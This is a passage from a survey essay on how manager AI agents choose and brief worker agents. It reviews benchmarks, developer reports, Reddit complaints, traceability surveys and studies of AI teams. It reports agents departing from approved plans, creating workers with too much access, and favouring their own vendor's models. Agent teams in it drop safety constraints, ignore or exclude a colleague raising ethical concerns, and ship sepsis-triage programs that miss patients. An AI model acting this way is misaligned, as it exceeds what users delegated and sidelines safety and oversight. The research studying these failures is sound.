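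Managers may also choose workers for reasons unrelated to skill. Only four managers preferred workers from their own vendor, choosing them at 1.5 to 3.7 times the chance rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest ratio, sending about 19 of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model, compared with about five expected by chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratio of 1.85 comes from about 5 delegations out of 27. Claude managers showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other Google model less often than chance. The chance rate is calculated as if all ten workers were equally suitable, so a manager that chose a model from its own vendor because it was good at the job would look biased.

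### Missed and unnecessary delegation

A manager has to decide whether to call a worker before it can choose one. Ding and colleagues measured this decision for eight managers, using reference plans that call for workers on 89 tasks and no workers on another 77. They also ran each model without workers to see whether delegation helped. The last column gives the difference in success rate with and without workers.

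| Manager | Missed delegation | Unnecessary delegation | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +10.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | +3.6 |

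Managers that missed fewer necessary delegations made more unnecessary ones. So these models differ a great deal in how readily they delegate, and less in how well they recognise the tasks that need it. GPT-5.6 Sol called workers on about 92% of the tasks that needed them and 93.5% of those that didn't, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Neither delegating readily nor delegating sparingly guarantees success, since Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 had nearly opposite habits and both gained 10.2 points.

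The list of workers also affects how readily a model delegates. When DeepSeek V4 Flash could delegate to a planner, a general explorer and a general coder, it missed 52.8% of the delegations it should have made and made 9.0% unnecessarily. When Ding and colleagues replaced the explorer and coder with six specialists, such as a financial analyst and a builder of office reports, it missed 16.8% and made 57.1% unnecessarily. If a shop splits its general support worker into several specialists, its manager might therefore start delegating complaints it used to answer itself.

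Ding and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the reference plans and told it to follow them. Its delegations matched the plans with a score of 92.5%, up from 47.4% with the specialists. On the tasks it delegated, however, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. When it succeeded, the published scores imply that it took about 13% fewer steps than the single agent and cost about 3.2 times as much. This step count includes only the slowest of any workers that ran in parallel. The researchers had written the plans to run work in parallel and keep the manager's context short, so a close match to them is a better sign of speed than of correctness.

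Two runs of one task show that the way a manager arranges its workers can affect how many steps the task takes. The models had to read course information and then produce a spreadsheet, a presentation and an online sheet. GLM-5.3 ran its workers in parallel and finished in 23 steps, compared with 36 alone. GPT-5.6 Sol called four workers one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone.

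Bad reports from workers can also spoil a result. In another task, a data analyst working for GPT-5.6 Sol returned an incomplete summary. The workers that wrote the spreadsheet and the email relied on it, and the run failed, although GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded alone. Ding and colleagues blame errors passed on in this way for 33 of the 45 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol lost by delegating.

Some of the differences between a manager and a single agent are not caused by workers. Ding and colleagues compared 1,328 pairs of runs across all models and tasks. In at least 559 pairs, the manager called no worker but still did better or worse than the single agent in success, steps or cost. The manager's longer instructions may explain part of this, but six of the eight models ran at temperature 1.0, so some of it is probably ordinary variation between runs. Over all the pairs, the manager succeeded in 130 where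 the single agent failed, and failed in 124 where the single agent succeeded.

### Which tasks benefit from workers?

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when delegation helps. It represents a run as a graph in which each step is a node. An arrow connects one step to a later one if the later step would go worse without the earlier one. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it would split the graph in two.

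Suppose the shop's fraud check takes five steps, and the next five steps need only its conclusion, "no strange logins". A single arrow then connects the two halves, so the fraud check is a good task to delegate. If the later steps repeatedly needed details of individual logins, many arrows would connect the halves, and a worker's short report would leave out information the manager needs.

The saving comes from shorter contexts. An agent rereads all its earlier steps before each new one, so if every step has length 1, a run of T steps costs

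0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2.

Ten steps by one agent cost 45. Splitting them evenly between two agents costs 25: 10 for each agent's five steps, plus 5 for carrying the first agent's conclusion through the second agent's steps. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a run at a bridge edge never raises this cost if the whole run is known in advance. In practice, a manager has to predict the bridges before the work is done, and it may predict them differently in two runs of the same task.

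The researchers compared a single agent, three earlier methods for creating workers, and their own method, SAIGE, which creates a worker only where it predicts a bridge edge. These are the scores with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Three earlier methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a software project from a description | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
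| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks with detailed instructions | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two programming benchmarks, all three earlier methods did worse than one agent. On research reports and everyday tasks, two of the three did better than one agent, and SAIGE did best. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were broadly similar. The contrast supports the theory, but the benchmarks differ in much besides task structure, so it doesn't show that task structure caused the difference. The results do suggest that when a manager delegates a task in only some runs, the runs with workers may have success rates several points lower on programming, while the runs without workers may do worse on everyday tasks.

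### When the manager has to delegate

Managers in *DecisionBench* could avoid delegating, which makes the effect of their choices hard to see. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removes that option. Its manager can't use tools or answer by itself, and it sees only part of the task. It has to create workers, give each a role and a brief, and choose a model for each from a fixed pool. The benchmark has 400 examples of eight kinds of task, including downloading the right files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing long surveys.

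With the same pool of worker models, average scores ranged from 25.2 with Qwen3-30B as manager to 50.5 with GPT-5.4. So the manager matters a great deal when the workers do all the hands-on work. But besides choosing workers, the managers split the task, wrote the briefs and combined the results, and any of these could explain the gap. A judging model rated the managers lower on combining results than on any other skill, including delegation.

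Another experiment comes closer to isolating the choice of worker. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tips, and profiles of how well each worker model had performed. Removing the profiles lowered its average score across four kinds of task by 2.5 points, more than removing the workflows (1.2) or the tips (1.8). Knowing how well each worker performs seems to help, but the effect is small for a test with 50 examples of each kind of task. The largest drop, 3.9 points in finding the causes of failures, is about two examples. The notes also came from runs on *SwarmBench* itself, so they may contain hints about the test.

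The choice of worker matters more when workers have different access rights. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with eleven agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the business systems its role allows, so a human resources agent can't edit code and has to ask an engineering agent to do it. The company has no single manager because any agent may delegate to others, but the delegating agent still has to choose whom to ask, when to ask and what to include in the brief. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

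Yu and colleagues describe three common failures in delegation. Agents fail to delegate when the task requires it, delegate with too little context, or delegate before the necessary work is ready. For example, an agent that is asked to publish an article but isn't sent the text will fail however capable it is. The agent that maintains the company's help articles had the lowest pass rate of the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it started the task than when it received work from others. Its low score was therefore partly due to what the other agents sent it.

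Errors also accumulate across the stages of a task. On multi-stage operational tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the stages and 5% of the whole tasks.

This benchmark's scoring limits what it can show about alternative routes. A stage passes only if every agent in the reference solution did its part. The judges accept equivalent actions and reasonable changes of order, but a run that reached the same result without one of those agents would probably fail.

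How well delegation works also depends on the model that manages it. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) tested software that their employer, Writer, built to run agents. On tasks that required delegation, completion rates were 0.86 for Writer's Palmyra X6, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.70 for Gemini 3.1, 0.58 for GLM 5.1, 0.45 for Gemini Flash 3.5 and 0.42 for Qwen 3.6. Ali and colleagues call this reliability, but a manager could complete 86% of tasks while choosing different workers every time. The test had only 22 tasks across nine areas, so each delegation score probably comes from a few tasks. Writer's older software couldn't delegate, so the test has no comparison without workers.

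### Does the route matter if the result holds?

The flat scores in *DecisionBench* could mean that variation in route is harmless. Managers reached the best worker between 7.5% and 29.5% of the time, yet the results hardly changed. Han's chains of agents also sometimes gave stable verdicts even when their traces differed. *DecisionBench* argues instead that final scores hide poor and costly delegation.

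Variation in the choice of worker is harmless only if the workers are nearly interchangeable. *DecisionBench* can't establish that they are, because its managers rarely delegated. Managers given only the workers' names delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA, 0.17 times on BFCL and 0.02 times on τ-bench. Across all five conditions, managers called a worker 89 times in 7,260 attempts at τ-bench tasks, so the steady scores there are almost no evidence about the workers.

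Even a large benefit from choosing well could go unnoticed at these rates. Suppose that reaching the best worker, instead of another one, raises the chance of solving a GAIA task by 30 points. Managers that looked up test results delegated 0.19 times per GAIA task and reached the best worker about 15 percentage points more often than managers with only names. The average score would then rise by

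0.19 × 0.15 × 30 ≈ 0.9 points,

and by less on the other two benchmarks. The uncertainty in the researchers' estimate is about 1.6 points either way, which is too large to detect such a gain.

The scores would also have to capture everything that matters about a run. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would give the shop's manager full marks for refunding the $80, even if the fraud worker had first frozen the customer's account for an hour. The results of individual tasks would have to stay the same too, because averages can stay steady while many tasks switch between success and failure.

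Final scores can be hiding poor delegation only if the workers that a benchmark ranks best really are better and managers gain something by choosing them. The evidence for this is mixed. Gao and colleagues' experiment with worker profiles modestly supports it. Ding and colleagues' experiment with reference plans counts against it, since near-perfect agreement with the plans left the success rate about the same. The delegations that matched the plans more closely didn't save money either.

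However, final scores can hide differences in cost. When Ali and colleagues replaced Writer's older software with the new version, the average cost of a task fell from $0.21 to $0.12, while task completion hardly changed (0.78 before, 0.81 after). This comparison covers the whole software, not just delegation, but a company that tracked only completion would have missed the 41% saving. In other cases, the problem does show up in the final score. GPT-5.6 Sol's unnecessary delegations came with a drop of 21.7 points in success and an extra cost of $4.20 per task.

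Neither interpretation holds for delegation in general. Where several capable models can do the same job with the same access, the choice among them has had little visible effect so far. In some of these tests, the results clearly depended on whether the manager delegated at all, what the brief contained and how workers' reports were checked. Where workers have different permissions, a worker without the permissions a job requires can't finish it. In the shop, any of the three workers could draft a polite explanation of a temporary hold, but only billing can return the $80.

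A more direct test would be to run the same task many times, assign the worker at random each time and compare the results. If the shop did this with past complaints in a test environment, it would learn which complaints any worker can handle and for which ones the result depends on the manager's choice of worker.

### One run per task

*DecisionBench* ran each combination of manager, task and condition once, and the number of comparisons that Ding and colleagues report corresponds to one per model and task. A single run can be used to grade the quality of a manager's choices but not to measure their stability.

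The best result in *DecisionBench*, a share of 29.5%, could therefore come from a manager that repeats its choices exactly in every run. It could also come from one that has a 29.5% chance of reaching the best worker on each delegation and spreads its other choices evenly, which would give an agreement rate of only about 14%. We can't tell which from the published run records, because no manager did the same task twice under the same condition.

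## Evidence from use: developers' reports, user studies and team experiments

Developers and users see the same systems run repeatedly, and some have described what goes wrong. They rarely count anything, but their accounts cover problems that arise in real work, including some that benchmarks leave out.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and a user's files. The manager makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts off very long contexts. It then creates workers, typically three to five at a time, waits for their reports and decides whether to create more.

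At first, Anthropic's engineers let the manager write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Similarly, if the shop's manager told billing and fraud to "look into the double charge", both might check the payments and leave the logins unchecked.

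Early managers also created as many as 50 workers for simple questions. In response, the engineers added rules to the manager's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The manager still has to judge how complex a question is, so two runs of a borderline question could use different numbers of workers.

According to Anthropic, agents behave differently between runs even with identical prompts. An agent might search three sources in one run and ten in another, and find the right answer both times. The engineers therefore had a language model score the finished report, mainly on its accuracy, completeness and sources, instead of grading each run against a fixed list of steps. The model also judged one aspect of the process, whether the system used the right tools a reasonable number of times.

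Anthropic also recommends judging the final state when agents change records, and adding checkpoints during complex tasks. Judging results suits a search system because an unnecessary search costs money but harms nobody. In the shop, if an account were frozen for an hour and then unfrozen, a tester would miss it unless a checkpoint fell within that hour.

Judging results also doesn't explain failures. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor source or a broken tool. They could diagnose such failures only after adding tracing to the live system. They also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, without reading individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. From these patterns they could see that the manager has started to call more workers, but probably not that its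 briefs have become vaguer.

Anthropic's way of releasing updates can make identical tasks take different routes. Because agents may be in the middle of a task when an update arrives, the engineers move traffic gradually from the old version to the new one and keep both running. Two people who ask the same question at the same time may therefore have it handled by managers with different instructions. Anthropic also says that small changes to the manager can alter its workers' behaviour unpredictably.

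The account shows that a developer met these problems in a working product, but it has no data on how often the manager changed its route. In Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, and systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. These figures are dated because Anthropic has since replaced both models several times.

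Later advice from developers is more cautious about using workers. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) states that single agents handle most business workflows effectively. Three months later, Anthropic observed that some teams choose an arrangement of agents because it sounds sophisticated, and advised them to start with the simplest arrangement that could work. In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that the main benefit of a worker is keeping material out of the manager's context, and that managers need explicit rules for when and how to delegate. Garg bases this on a single incident and calls the work exploratory.

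### What users complain about

Developers choose what to publish about their own products, so users' complaints are a useful check. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used a language model to find cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such reports in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, which the researchers call MANDATE. On average across the categories, the model missed about a third of the failures that people identified in a sample of 95 posts, but 95% of the labels it assigned were correct.

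Four categories concern how an agent plans its work or chooses a method.

| Category | What the user reports | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution deviation | The agent departs from an agreed plan or skips expected steps | 763 | 11.5% |
| Resource inefficiency | The agent chooses a needlessly slow or costly method | 603 | 9.1% |
| Planning failure | The agent's plan doesn't fit the task or is too complicated | 117 | 1.8% |
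| Unsanctioned delegation | The agent creates unnecessary workers or gives them too much access | 42 | 0.6% |

Users complained more than six times as often about departures from a plan as about the plan itself. This suggests that approving a manager's plan in advance doesn't guarantee that the manager will follow it. One complaint about method was that an agent called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have been enough.

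The last category is the closest to a manager model's choices. Mittal and colleagues had a language model write short scenarios based on the posts. In one, a user asks a programming assistant to tidy up a small script. The assistant used to sketch a plan and start editing, but since a recent update it launches a "discovery worker" to explore the whole project. Here the update changed the route, although the scenario is a composite and not a record of one run.

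These shares don't measure how often agents fail, because people are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual experiences and most of the largest communities discuss programming. The 42 reports of unsanctioned delegation can't be turned into a rate, because the posts don't show how many tasks went well or how many of the users had agents that could call workers at all.

Mittal and colleagues tested how well the Reddit posts reflect users' experience by surveying 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. Categories that were common on Reddit were no more likely to be common among these users (rank correlation 0.03). For example, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent give in to a user's mistaken view, but only 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. On Reddit, exposed private information made up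 2.5% of reports, and giving in to a mistaken view made up 1.4%.

The survey also has limits. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Almost half of the participants were software engineers. Participants could report only what they had noticed, and they rated unsanctioned delegation as serious and hard to notice.

Differences in route between runs of the same task are even harder to notice, because most users give an agent a task only once. They can compare its actions with the plan they approved, but not with a second run.

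### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions?

An organisation that runs the agents can see more than a single user can, if it keeps the evidence. The figure that companies often quote comes from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of respondents can reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" in all the environments where the agents run, 46% can do so only in some, 9% can't do so at all, and 16% are unsure.

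Strata, a company that sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, describes the 28% as organisations that can trace actions to a "human sponsor", which is a stricter condition than the survey's published wording. If the shop can trace a frozen account to its complaints software, but not to anyone responsible for that software, it meets the survey's condition but not Strata's.

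Strata has a commercial interest in the result. It paid for the survey and helped write the questions, although the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) did the analysis. Strata also notes that only 21% keep a real-time inventory of their agents. A company without such an inventory may still log every action, so this figure doesn't support Strata's conclusion that nearly 80% of organisations deploying agents can't tell in real time what the agents are doing or who is responsible.

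The survey received 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Respondents assessed their own organisations, and nobody tested whether they could trace a particular action. Only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, so some answers probably concern trials or plans.

Even if the 28% figure is correct, it doesn't measure how many organisations can reconstruct a route, because an organisation can trace an action to the person or system behind it without knowing which workers the manager called, or why. In the same survey, 45% reported tracing sessions from end to end. This is closer to reconstructing a route, but the question wasn't specifically about managers and workers.

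Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a literature review with no sponsor's product to sell. They reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendors' marketing. Although they don't estimate a percentage, they conclude that few documented systems reliably meet three conditions at once: people can trace each important action to a person, the action stays within what that person delegated, and the person can contest it afterwards.

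### When the brief leaves out a constraint

Researchers can study what delegation changes by giving the same task to a team of agents and to a single agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on ten consulting tasks and two programming tasks. In the programming teams, a manager split the work and assigned the parts to coders. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles for the model less closely.

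Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to the way managers divide work. Each worker thought about its own small part, and teams tended to overlook constraints that the manager hadn't written into the brief. One task was to build a program that recommends news articles, some of them false. Single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always used a language model without such safeguards.

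In the consulting teams, agents chose whom to email. When one agent raised an ethical concern, others sometimes ignored it and left that agent out of later messages. A manager would be doing something similar if it stopped calling the fraud worker because that worker kept objecting to refunds, and the final answer would then contain no sign of the objection.

Shen and colleagues ran each programming task 50 times, so we can estimate how often two runs use the same method. On the news task, 37 of the 50 teams relied on a language model alone. Depending on which methods the other 13 used, two teams would use the same method about 55% to 62% of the time. Among single agents, 30 of 50 chose the combined approach, so two agents would use the same method about 37% to 52% of the time. On the other programming task, teams tried a wider variety of methods than single agents did. Adding a manager therefore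 doesn't always make the choice of method less predictable. However, these figures describe the finished programs, and two teams could build the same kind of program by different routes.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the difference between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and the second programming task, but it stayed the same size on the news task.

### Who checks the whole result?

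In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams do worse and what helps. Each of their programming teams had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. It therefore didn't decide whether to delegate or how many workers to use, and its choice of worker mattered little because the coders were alike. It could still vary how it split the work and what it wrote in the briefs.

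One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, or $100,000 for the 100 test patients. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the patients had sepsis and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each would cost at least $108,000. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches, and a lower score usually goes with a lower cost.

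With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a version of the news task, where a program's safety score is higher if it recommends fewer false articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the others had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task doesn't predict a small gap on another.

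Han's verdicts depended on how he arranged the agents. Similarly, a manager that delegates in some runs and works alone in others could produce programs with very different priorities from the same request.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used a language model to check the agents' transcripts for whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents, even though nine agents have more chances to do so than one.

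The researchers then compared runs in which agents had behaved alike in these three respects. If the behaviours explain why an arrangement beats an ordinary team, its advantage should shrink in this comparison. The table gives each advantage in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Advantage on sepsis | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours | Advantage on news |
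|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on sepsis but only 16% on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility explains little of the gap there. The 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's result in advance. It had to support each label with a quotation, but seeing the results may still have strengthened the apparent link between behaviour and score.

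The manager makes one of the eight coders the safety lead, who is responsible for the safety of the complete program and can change any file. On the sepsis task, this helped mainly because teams with a lead tested the program, found that it missed patients and fixed it. Telling every coder to take responsibility didn't reliably help. Neither did telling coders to report problems to the manager, possibly because a coder who never runs the complete program has nothing to report. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in only 7% of runs on that task, compared with 27% on sepsis.

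The manager writes the safety document before it splits the task. The document sets out the safety requirements for the whole program, and every coder receives it along with its own part. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own parts. That fits Shen and colleagues' observation about missing constraints, since the document gives every worker the same constraint. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, and on sepsis it also raised the scores of the worst runs to the single-agent range.

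A shop that copied the idea would have to give one worker, the safety lead, broad access. To correct any mistake in handling a complaint, the lead would need to be able to reverse both a refund and a freeze, although the shop had deliberately given those powers to different workers.

The consulting experiments included teams with and without managers, but they don't show which is safer. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, teams without managers scored 0.81 points lower than a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and teams with managers scored 0.95 lower. In the four scenarios with complete data, the order reversed, with gaps of 0.68 for teams without managers and 0.51 for teams with them.

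Srinivasan and colleagues ran each programming arrangement about 30 times per model. On sepsis, the model and the arrangement together explain only 21% of the variation in safety scores. Some of the rest arises because an arrangement can suit one model better than another, and some arises between runs with an identical setup. In those runs, the manager may have split the task differently, or the coders may have handled similar briefs differently. Srinivasan and colleagues don't separate these two causes, but anyone with the transcripts could do so by comparing the manager's eight briefs across runs.

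## Engineering tests: fixing or narrowing the route

Developers who can't accept this much variation between runs can take some of the choice away from the manager. At one extreme they write the route in code, and at the other they only give the manager advice about it. Tests of these designs mostly measured accuracy, cost and speed. None reported how often two runs of the same task took the same route, although their figures sometimes allow a rough estimate.

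### Routes written in code

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a program should control the whole process and call a language model only where a step needs reasoning. They say that programming languages perfectly handle looping, branching and sequencing, which must happen exactly as specified, while language models are good at steps with no single correct output, such as summarising a text or judging whether a check has passed. They conclude that it is a category error to give looping, branching and sequencing to a system that samples every output.

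Their example is a task that involves fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A model that runs the loop itself may fetch page 1 twice, leave out page 5 or stop early, whereas three lines of code always cover all eight pages. A better model makes fewer such mistakes, but they still add up. If a manager gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets through fifty steps only about 61% of the time. (A real manager may notice a missing page and go back for it, so this figure is pessimistic.)

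For the refund complaint, the code might look like this:

```
charges = settled_charges(order)
if len(charges) < 2:
    support("Explain the temporary hold")
elif fraud("Has anyone else used this card?") == "no":
    billing("Refund the duplicate charge of $80")
else:
    pass_to_person(order)
```

Billing can no longer pay before the fraud check. Testing is also easier because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a tester can replace a model's reply with a fixed one and check what the program does next. The shop could test all three branches in three runs instead of waiting for a rare route to occur.

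Two live runs can still diverge, as they did in Han's fixed chains of agents, because the fraud worker may return "no" in one run and "unclear" in the next.

The code can also be wrong every time. Suppose the shop charges separately for each parcel, and a $160 order went out in two parcels. The code finds two settled charges of $80 and no sign of fraud, so it refunds one of them on every run. The shop loses $80 on each such order, even though the routing entropy is zero.

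The category-error argument is convincing for loops and for checks that must always happen, but weaker for the choice of worker. Deciding whether an unclear complaint belongs with billing or fraud takes judgement, and Qi and colleagues assign such judgements to the model. Their design lets the program query a model about which stage should come next and branch on the answer, so two runs may take different branches even though the developer wrote them all in advance. Qi and colleagues also accept that a model may be better at organising open-ended work with no known structure, such as brainstorming, and they limit their claim to tasks whose structure is known.

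Their test doesn't settle the matter either. Their agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to operate a computer through its screen, and its main loop is only about 150 lines of Python. In the three areas of the OSWorld benchmark that they targeted, it completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without their software completed 72.1%, and the best other system they list completed 80.4%, both with up to 100 steps. But the comparison changes all the software around the model, and the agent has no workers to choose between.

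### A fixed rule for who answers

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) keeps several models but fixes how they work together. For each exam question, one model writes three sub-questions. Three models from different companies then analyse one sub-question each, and a final model uses the analyses to pick the answer. The order, the number of workers and the assignment of sub-questions never change, and all the models run at temperature zero. A simpler majority vote used for comparison breaks ties by a fixed order of priority.

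| Test (300 questions each) | ORCH | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 81.3% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 73.3% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | 44.0% | 39.7% |

ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote and took 11 to 18 seconds per question instead of 3. Its lead over the best single model on MMLU could be due to chance. Extra reasoning probably explains part of the larger gains, since each of ORCH's workers wrote about 500 words, while the single models answered in roughly a second.

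Zhou and Chan call the system deterministic at the level of its rules. Those rules fix the route, but a model still writes the sub-questions, so the briefs can differ. The models also run on other companies' servers, and Zhou and Chan warn that outputs may drift. They ran the three single models on the same 300 MMLU questions in two experiments. Grok's accuracy was 76.7% in one and 75.0% in the other, and GPT-4o-mini's was 68.3% and 69.7%. At least five of Grok's answers and four of GPT-4o-mini's must have changed between experiments, even though the temperature was zero.

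The shop could borrow the idea by having a model score each worker's fit for a complaint and having code pick the highest score, with any tie going to billing. The same scores would then always lead to the same worker. But if rounding on a busy server swaps two workers' scores of 0.501 and 0.499, the complaint goes to a different worker, and the tie rule doesn't apply because the scores aren't equal. Treating every gap below 0.05 as a tie only moves the problem to complaints with a gap of about 0.05.

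An optional part of ORCH adapts to experience. It keeps a running average of each model's recent performance,

new average = α × latest result + (1 − α) × old average,

and uses these averages to choose which model splits the question and which gives the final answer. The same history always leads to the same choice, but in use the history keeps changing. Suppose the shop sets α to 0.2, and billing's average is 0.80 against fraud's 0.78. One failure by billing lowers its average to 0.64, and the next identical complaint goes to fraud. An auditor could reproduce that choice only with the averages as they stood at the time.

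The adaptive version scored 82.0% on MMLU and 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, but neither gain over the fixed version was statistically significant. It also needs feedback on whether each answer was right, which a shop may not have for weeks. Zhou and Chan acknowledge that fixed rules for combining answers can still produce confident but wrong answers.

### A separate trained router

A developer can also give the choice of worker to a small, dedicated model. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to choose among eleven search agents, each with its own field, such as finance, patents or genomics. The router gives its choice as a single number, adding up the numbers of the agents it picks. For example, the general web agent is 1 and the academic agent is 2, so 3 means both. The router also writes keywords and a date range for the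 search, so it takes over part of the work of writing the brief.

The researchers first trained the router on 56,000 queries that larger models had labelled with the right agents. After this stage, its choices were an exact match for the labels 89.4% of the time. In a second stage, with 11,000 queries, the chosen agents ran their searches, and the router's reward depended partly on the quality of the results. The router could therefore learn that an agent does badly on some queries that seem to fit its field. When asked for a structural analysis of a particular protein, two general models chose the genomics agent, while the trained router chose the academic one, which covers the literature on protein structure.

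On a scale from 0 to 1, search results scored 0.771 on average when the router chose the agents, 0.594 when Amazon Nova Lite did and 0.552 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. On queries selected because the obvious specialist was a poor fit, the router scored 0.918, Nova Lite 0.539 and Haiku 0.490. The router took 0.12 seconds per choice, compared with 0.68 for Nova Lite and 2.5 for Haiku.

These gains are hard to interpret because of how the score is calculated. It divides the value of the ten results in the order they appeared by their value in the best order, so ten results that are all barely relevant would get a perfect 1. A search gets 0 only if none of its results are relevant, so the averages may mostly reflect how often each router's choice led to a search that found nothing relevant. Kondapalli and colleagues also describe their router as more consistent because its scores varied less, but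 they measured that variation across different queries, not across repeated runs of the same query.

Such a router could still make an auditor's work easier. It is small enough to run on one graphics card, so the shop could store an exact copy and run an old complaint through it years later, whereas a large provider may have withdrawn its model by then. But the router can choose only among the workers it was trained on, so if the shop adds a worker for gift cards, somebody must retrain the router before it can use that worker. The researchers leave that problem to future work.

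### One complaint, two workers

*Routing Agents with Jev and Laya* (Dubois, 2026) describes replacing the manager in a demonstration app for a car-rental company with a decision model. The manager could call agents for reservations, weather, costs and general questions. A decision model takes a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer rather than text. Ordinary code then called the agent with the highest probability, logged the choice, and sent any unrecognised answer to the general agent.

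*Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2* (2026) reports that Jev, a commercial decision model, gave the right agent a probability of at least 0.98 for every clear request but handled mixed requests poorly. When a customer asked whether a convertible was worth the extra money for a weekend in Nice if it might rain, the weather agent got 0.59 and the costs agent got 0.02. The weather agent wrote a sensible answer about rain. A second check, for whether the reply addressed the request, passed it with a score of 0.96, although no agent had looked at the price. A customer who asked separately about the price and the weather was sent to the general agent.

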